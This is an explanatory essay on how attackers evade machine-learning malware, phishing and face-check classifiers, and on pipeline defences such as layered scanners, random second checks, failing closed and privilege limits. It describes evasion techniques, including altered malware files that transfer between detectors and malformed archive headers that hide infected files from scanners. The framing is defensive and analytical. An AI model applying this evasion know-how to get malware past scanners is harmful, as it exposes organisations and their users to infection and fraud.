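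A stricter similarity threshold would make such evasion harder, but it would also flag more ordinary users, who submit similar inputs too. The 2026 paper gives the example of still images from a security camera. A mail service would have the same problem with a newsletter sent to a million people. Chance matches also become more common as more queries are stored. If two unrelated queries had a one-in-a-billion chance of looking similar, a defence that stores 100 million queries would wrongly flag nearly 10% of new ones.

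Another approach looks for queries close to the boundary between two categories, where attackers tend to search. The 2026 paper points out that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably already close to success.

Monitoring can't help when attackers have their own copy of the model, as they did with Cylance and Magika. It is more promising for card payments, where the bank sees every attempt and can already link those made with the same card.

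### Limits that better models would not remove

Every defence of this kind assumes limits on what the attacker will do, such as using only the attacks seen in training, editing only a certain number of bytes or only increasing certain features, but real attackers don't have to stay within them. The delayed logos that misled phishing detectors didn't alter the finished page, and a stolen video fed in place of a camera's output may be identical to a genuine one. A certificate for small changes to an image would still be valid in both cases, but it wouldn't stop either attack.

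False positives matter even more for a detector of altered inputs than for an ordinary malware classifier, because only some malware is altered. One detector that Tramèr examined missed up to 19% of attacks while rejecting up to 20% of unaltered images. At a mail service with a million attachments a day, a 20% false-positive rate would hold back about 200,000 files.

Error rates measured in the laboratory may also be too optimistic. Saha and colleagues trained a version of MalConv on older programs, and it was 98.9% accurate on test files from one of the same collections. Even with no attack, it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the newer harmless programs they had gathered, because ordinary software had changed.

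An attacker does not need to alter a malicious file that the model already misses. Robustness does not help here, because a certificate guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same. A wrong answer can also be certified if the model classifies a malicious file as harmless by a large margin.

Hardening a model can even make this problem worse. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary detector catches 95% of unaltered malware but only 38% of malware altered to evade it. A hardened detector catches 80% and 64%. If a share *q* of all malware is altered in this way, the two detection rates are

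ordinary: 95% − 57% × *q*

hardened: 80% − 16% × *q*.

The hardened detector does better only if *q* is above about 37%. A company that rarely sees such attacks would catch less malware after installing it. But the hardened detector could quickly become the better choice if attackers noticed that the ordinary one was easy to evade and began altering most of their files.

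## Defences in the rest of the pipeline

If a classifier will sometimes be wrong whatever its designers do, defences elsewhere in the pipeline have to limit the damage. Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging these defences by "work factor", an old principle in computer security. A good defence requires far more effort from an attacker than from the defender, even if it can't stop every attack.

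NIST (2025) warns that many defences against attacks on AI rest on tests rather than proofs. It suggests that organisations relying on AI in high-stakes settings may need measures beyond adversarial testing, and that they will have to combine defences for models with ordinary good practice in software security. The CERT Coordination Center had earlier given similar advice to Cylance's customers, telling them to keep other layers of protection. How much another layer helps depends on whether the same input also gets past it.

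### Two detectors and one altered file

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of malware. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. In general, the share that gets past both is

*P*(A misses and B misses) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A missed).

Now suppose an attack beats detector A 90% of the time, and 60% of the files that beat A also beat B. Then 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of the files get past both. An operator who knew about the attack on A but assumed that B would still miss only 10% of the files reaching it would have expected 9% to get past both.

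The same attack often evades more than one detector. According to *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021), an attack transfers between two malware detectors to the extent that both rely heavily on the same features. Two products may also be the same detector under different names. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) tested ten leading antivirus products but reported on only nine, because two from the same company gave identical results.

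Extra detectors also raise more false alarms. If A and B each flag 0.1% of harmless files and the system blocks anything that either flags, it could block up to 2,000 harmless files in a million, compared with 1,000 for one detector alone. Blocking a file only when both flag it would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then need to evade only one detector.

### Measured transfer between detectors

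In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) altered 500 malicious PDFs until all of them got past Hidost, a research detector that examines a PDF's internal structure. They then tried the altered files on other detectors. A copy of PDFrate missed 387 of them (77.4%), but Gmail's scanner missed only three (0.6%).

Evasion transferred very unevenly between the two research detectors. Only two of 500 files altered to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost, because the changes had little effect on the structure that Hidost examines. But more than three-quarters of the files altered to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate. A defender who ran both detectors and tested them only with files aimed at PDFrate would have wrongly concluded that the pair was almost unbeatable.

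The 0.6% figure for Gmail was also misleading, because the files had been designed for a different detector. When Xu and colleagues targeted Gmail's scanner directly, two attempts got 35.5% and 47.1% of 380 files past it. Gmail's scanner has changed since then, but a low transfer rate still shows only how well a detector handles attacks designed for a different one.

The same caution applies to *PhantomCall*. It treats the four- to fivefold drop in its attack's success against commercial engines as a measure of how much layered detection helps, but the attack targeted only research models.

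Results for other Windows malware vary widely. *URET* (2023) altered 38 malicious files, and the average detection rate among engines on VirusTotal fell from 82% to 58%. One engine caught only 6%. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), two attacks tuned to a research model evaded leading antivirus products only 2–3% of the time. Random changes evaded them 11.65% of the time on average and 34.48% at most. The tuned attacks may have exploited quirks of the research model that the commercial products didn't share.

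Detectors with different designs do not necessarily make independent errors. *MAB-Malware* (2020) found high transfer between two research models, although one reads a program's raw bytes and the other uses features computed from the file. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found much less transfer, with an attack that cut the detection rate of the byte-reading model MalConv from 80% to 38% but had relatively little effect on two other detectors. Defenders therefore have to test the detectors they actually use against attacks aimed at all of them together.

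Evtimov and colleagues left open whether an attacker could make one input that fools both a model and the model that checks it. For systems that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, NIST reports that researchers have since found efficient ways to attack more than one kind at once. It adds that redundant information does not by itself make a model more robust.

Attacking several checks may still take more attempts. Evtimov and colleagues seldom broke a system on their first try, even though they knew its code and its models' parameters. They suggest that a system should stop accepting inputs from someone who has sent several bad ones.

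A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses information the attacker can't easily change. Checking a bank's own records or a passport chip's digital signature is therefore more likely to be independent than running another model on the same picture.

### Choosing which files get a second check

To save money, an operator might send only the files that score near the classifier's threshold to several scanners. This catches ordinary borderline mistakes, but it would have skipped the altered copy of Mimikatz, which Cylance's model scored as clearly harmless.

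One remedy is to add a random sample of the files that the classifier confidently accepts. Suppose a mail service sends 1% of them to a second scanner. If an attacker sends the same file to 1,000 people, the chance that the service checks at least one copy is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

If the second scanner flags the file, the service can remove the other copies. A single file sent to one person has only a 1% chance of reaching the second scanner. Random checks therefore protect against mass attacks with little extra scanning, but they offer poor protection against targeted attacks. They are also less useful if the attacker makes every copy different.

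### When a scanner and a program read a file differently

Several scanners can also fail together by misreading a file's format. Before a scanner can examine a file's contents, it has to identify the file's type and parse it, which means dividing it into its parts. The program that opens the file does the same with different code. If their results differ, the program may open malicious content that the scanner never examined.

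Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, found 45 attacks of this kind and tested them on 36 antivirus scanners. All 36 were vulnerable to some of the attacks. The researchers used simple, well-known test viruses and altered only the information around the malicious code, such as the headers that describe a file's type and layout.

In one test, an archive contained a harmless file followed by an infected one, and a header gave a false length for the harmless file. Of the 36 scanners, 35 relied on that length and missed the infected file. The program that unpacked the archive detected that the header's checksum was wrong, skipped the damaged entry and extracted the infected file. Most scanners ignored checksums because a damaged archive can still contain a virus, but this made them read the archive differently from the program they were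 supposed to protect.

Writing a better parser is harder than it sounds, because a mail scanner rarely knows which program the recipient will use. If *P*ᵢ(*x*) is the content that program *i* extracts from file *x*, the scanner has to examine

*P*₁(*x*) ∪ *P*₂(*x*) ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ(*x*),

which is everything that any of the *n* programs might extract. This includes whatever each program can recover from a damaged file. When Jana and Shmatikov tried one malformed archive on three Linux programs, one extracted the contents with a warning and the other two failed. Blocking all malformed files would cause too many false positives, since the researchers cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows programs depart from the official format in some way.

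Using several scanners helps somewhat, because most of the 45 attacks worked on only some of the 36 scanners. But a few got past all 36, and an attacker can combine compatible attacks in one file. For files with a disguised type, Jana and Shmatikov suggest scanning the file as every type it matches. An attacker could overload such a scanner with files that match very many types, so it would also need to reject any file with an abnormal number of matches.

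The scanner and the program could also share their parsing code. The open-source scanner ClamAV used a standard library to unpack one common format, and two of the attacks on that format failed against it. But scanners that share code also share its faults, so a second scanner would repeat the first one's parsing mistakes. CERT Coordination Center's *Archive::Zip may not properly parse the file sizes of Zip archives* (2004) warned that one faulty library could treat the files in an archive as empty, so any antivirus product that used it might miss malware.

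### The retracted ZIP report

A disagreement between a scanner and another program is not always a vulnerability. The header of a ZIP archive, for example, names the method used to compress the contents. If an attacker changes that entry, antivirus software may fail to decompress the contents and so miss any malware inside. The CERT Coordination Center withdrew a warning about such malformed archives in March 2026 (*Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"*, 2026).

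Further tests showed that the standard tools on Windows and Linux can't unpack such an archive, contrary to the assumption in the original report. They rely on the false entry too, and stop with an error. Only a custom program that ignores the entry can recover the malware.

This makes the attack much less useful. An attacker who can already run a custom program on the victim's computer has got past the defences another way, and could just as well have sent an encrypted file for that program to decrypt. The CERT Coordination Center reclassified the technique as obfuscation because it does not meaningfully break any security boundary. The center contrasts this case with the one in its *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* (2004), where false file sizes could hide malware and the attacker needed no special unpacking tool.

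Cisco, the only one of 29 listed vendors to provide a statement, confirmed that ClamAV can't scan these archives and said it would consider an improvement. The CERT Coordination Center suggests that vendors alert customers to malformed headers, so that files that can't be scanned don't pass without a warning.

### When a check gives no usable answer

Some of the scanners that Jana and Shmatikov tested marked a file clean because they could not decompress it. Another did so because the file's stated size exceeded the scanner's memory limit. These scanners failed open, so the attacker only had to stop the scan, not make the malware look harmless. A timeout, an unknown file type or a language model's refusal creates the same opportunity if the pipeline records it as "clean".

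A safer design treats "no answer" as a separate result and fails closed, holding the file until another check clears or blocks it. However, reviewing held files can take a lot of staff time. A service that receives a million files a day and holds 0.1% of them has 1,000 to review. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts.

An attacker can deliberately make this worse by sending unreadable files, and 10,000 of them would add 833 hours of work. The service would then have to delay legitimate mail or fail open by releasing unchecked files. A slower automatic scanner could reduce the load. If it settled 90% of the 1,000 ordinary cases, reviewers would have about eight hours of work a day.

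Whether to hold an input depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that an unanswered input is malicious, *L* the loss if a malicious one gets through and *H* the cost of holding a harmless one. Ignoring the cost of reviewing malicious inputs, holding is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

If holding a harmless file costs €5 and letting a malicious one through would cause €10,000 of damage, the service should hold any unanswered file with more than about a 0.05% chance of being malicious. If the damage would be only €50, the threshold rises to about 9%. The same company might therefore be right to fail closed for programs sent to its accounts department and fail open for pictures posted on an internal message board.

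Real review queues can be long even when nobody is trying to flood them. The commercial phishing detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about 150 hours.

The independence of human review also depends on the evidence reviewers receive. A reviewer who opens the original file or checks a page's address may notice what the classifier missed, but one who reads only the classifier's explanation of its verdict will probably repeat its mistake.

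### Watching what happens after admission

Malware that gets past a scanner still has to do something harmful when it runs, which gives the defender another chance to catch it. *MAB-Malware* tested this with 30 ransomware samples, altered to evade the part of an antivirus product that examines files without running them. Two of the three commercial products blocked the samples when they ran. The third let all 30 encrypt the computer's files and display their ransom demands, although its online version detected every sample.

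This was a small preliminary test, but it supports the idea that behaviour is harder to disguise than a file's appearance. It also shows how a layer of defence can stop working without being attacked. The third product relied heavily on its cloud service, so a computer that lost its connection might have lost most of its protection.

Security products that miss malware at first may catch it later, but detection improves slowly. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) retested malware that had been on connected computers for a month and found that evasion rates had fallen by between 1 and 15 percentage points across seven security products. Some attacks do their harm much sooner than that. Ransomware can do its damage in minutes, and a recipient may open a malicious message before the mail service removes it. Monitoring helps most when the harm builds up slowly or the operator can reverse it, as when a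 bank blocks a stolen card after its first fraudulent payment.

### Limiting what one verdict can authorise

A system can also reduce the harm from a wrong verdict by limiting what the verdict permits. Suppose 50 fraudsters a year get past a bank's remote face check, and each can move €20,000 through the new account before the bank notices. The bank's exposure is €1 million. If new accounts can move only €1,000 until the customer provides further evidence, the exposure falls to €50,000, even though the face check is no better. The limit inconveniences honest customers who need to make a large payment soon after opening an account.

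The same principle applies to software. Jana and Shmatikov propose dividing an application so that its file-parsing code runs with few privileges and passes the results to a scanner before the rest of the application uses them. Malware that takes over the parser then gains only the parser's limited privileges. This design also removes the disagreement between parsers, because the scanner examines what the application has read. It requires antivirus companies and application developers to agree on a common interface, which in 2012 existed only for some archive programs.

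Stored verdicts also need limits because they can delay repairs. Evtimov and colleagues found that systems which keep a model's past outputs often have to run the old version alongside the new one until they have enough new data, so attackers can go on exploiting a known weakness. The researchers had more success leaving the classifier unchanged and putting separate checks around it, which engineers could update quickly after a new attack. But they also found that methods for keeping invalid inputs away from a model were often less robust than the model.
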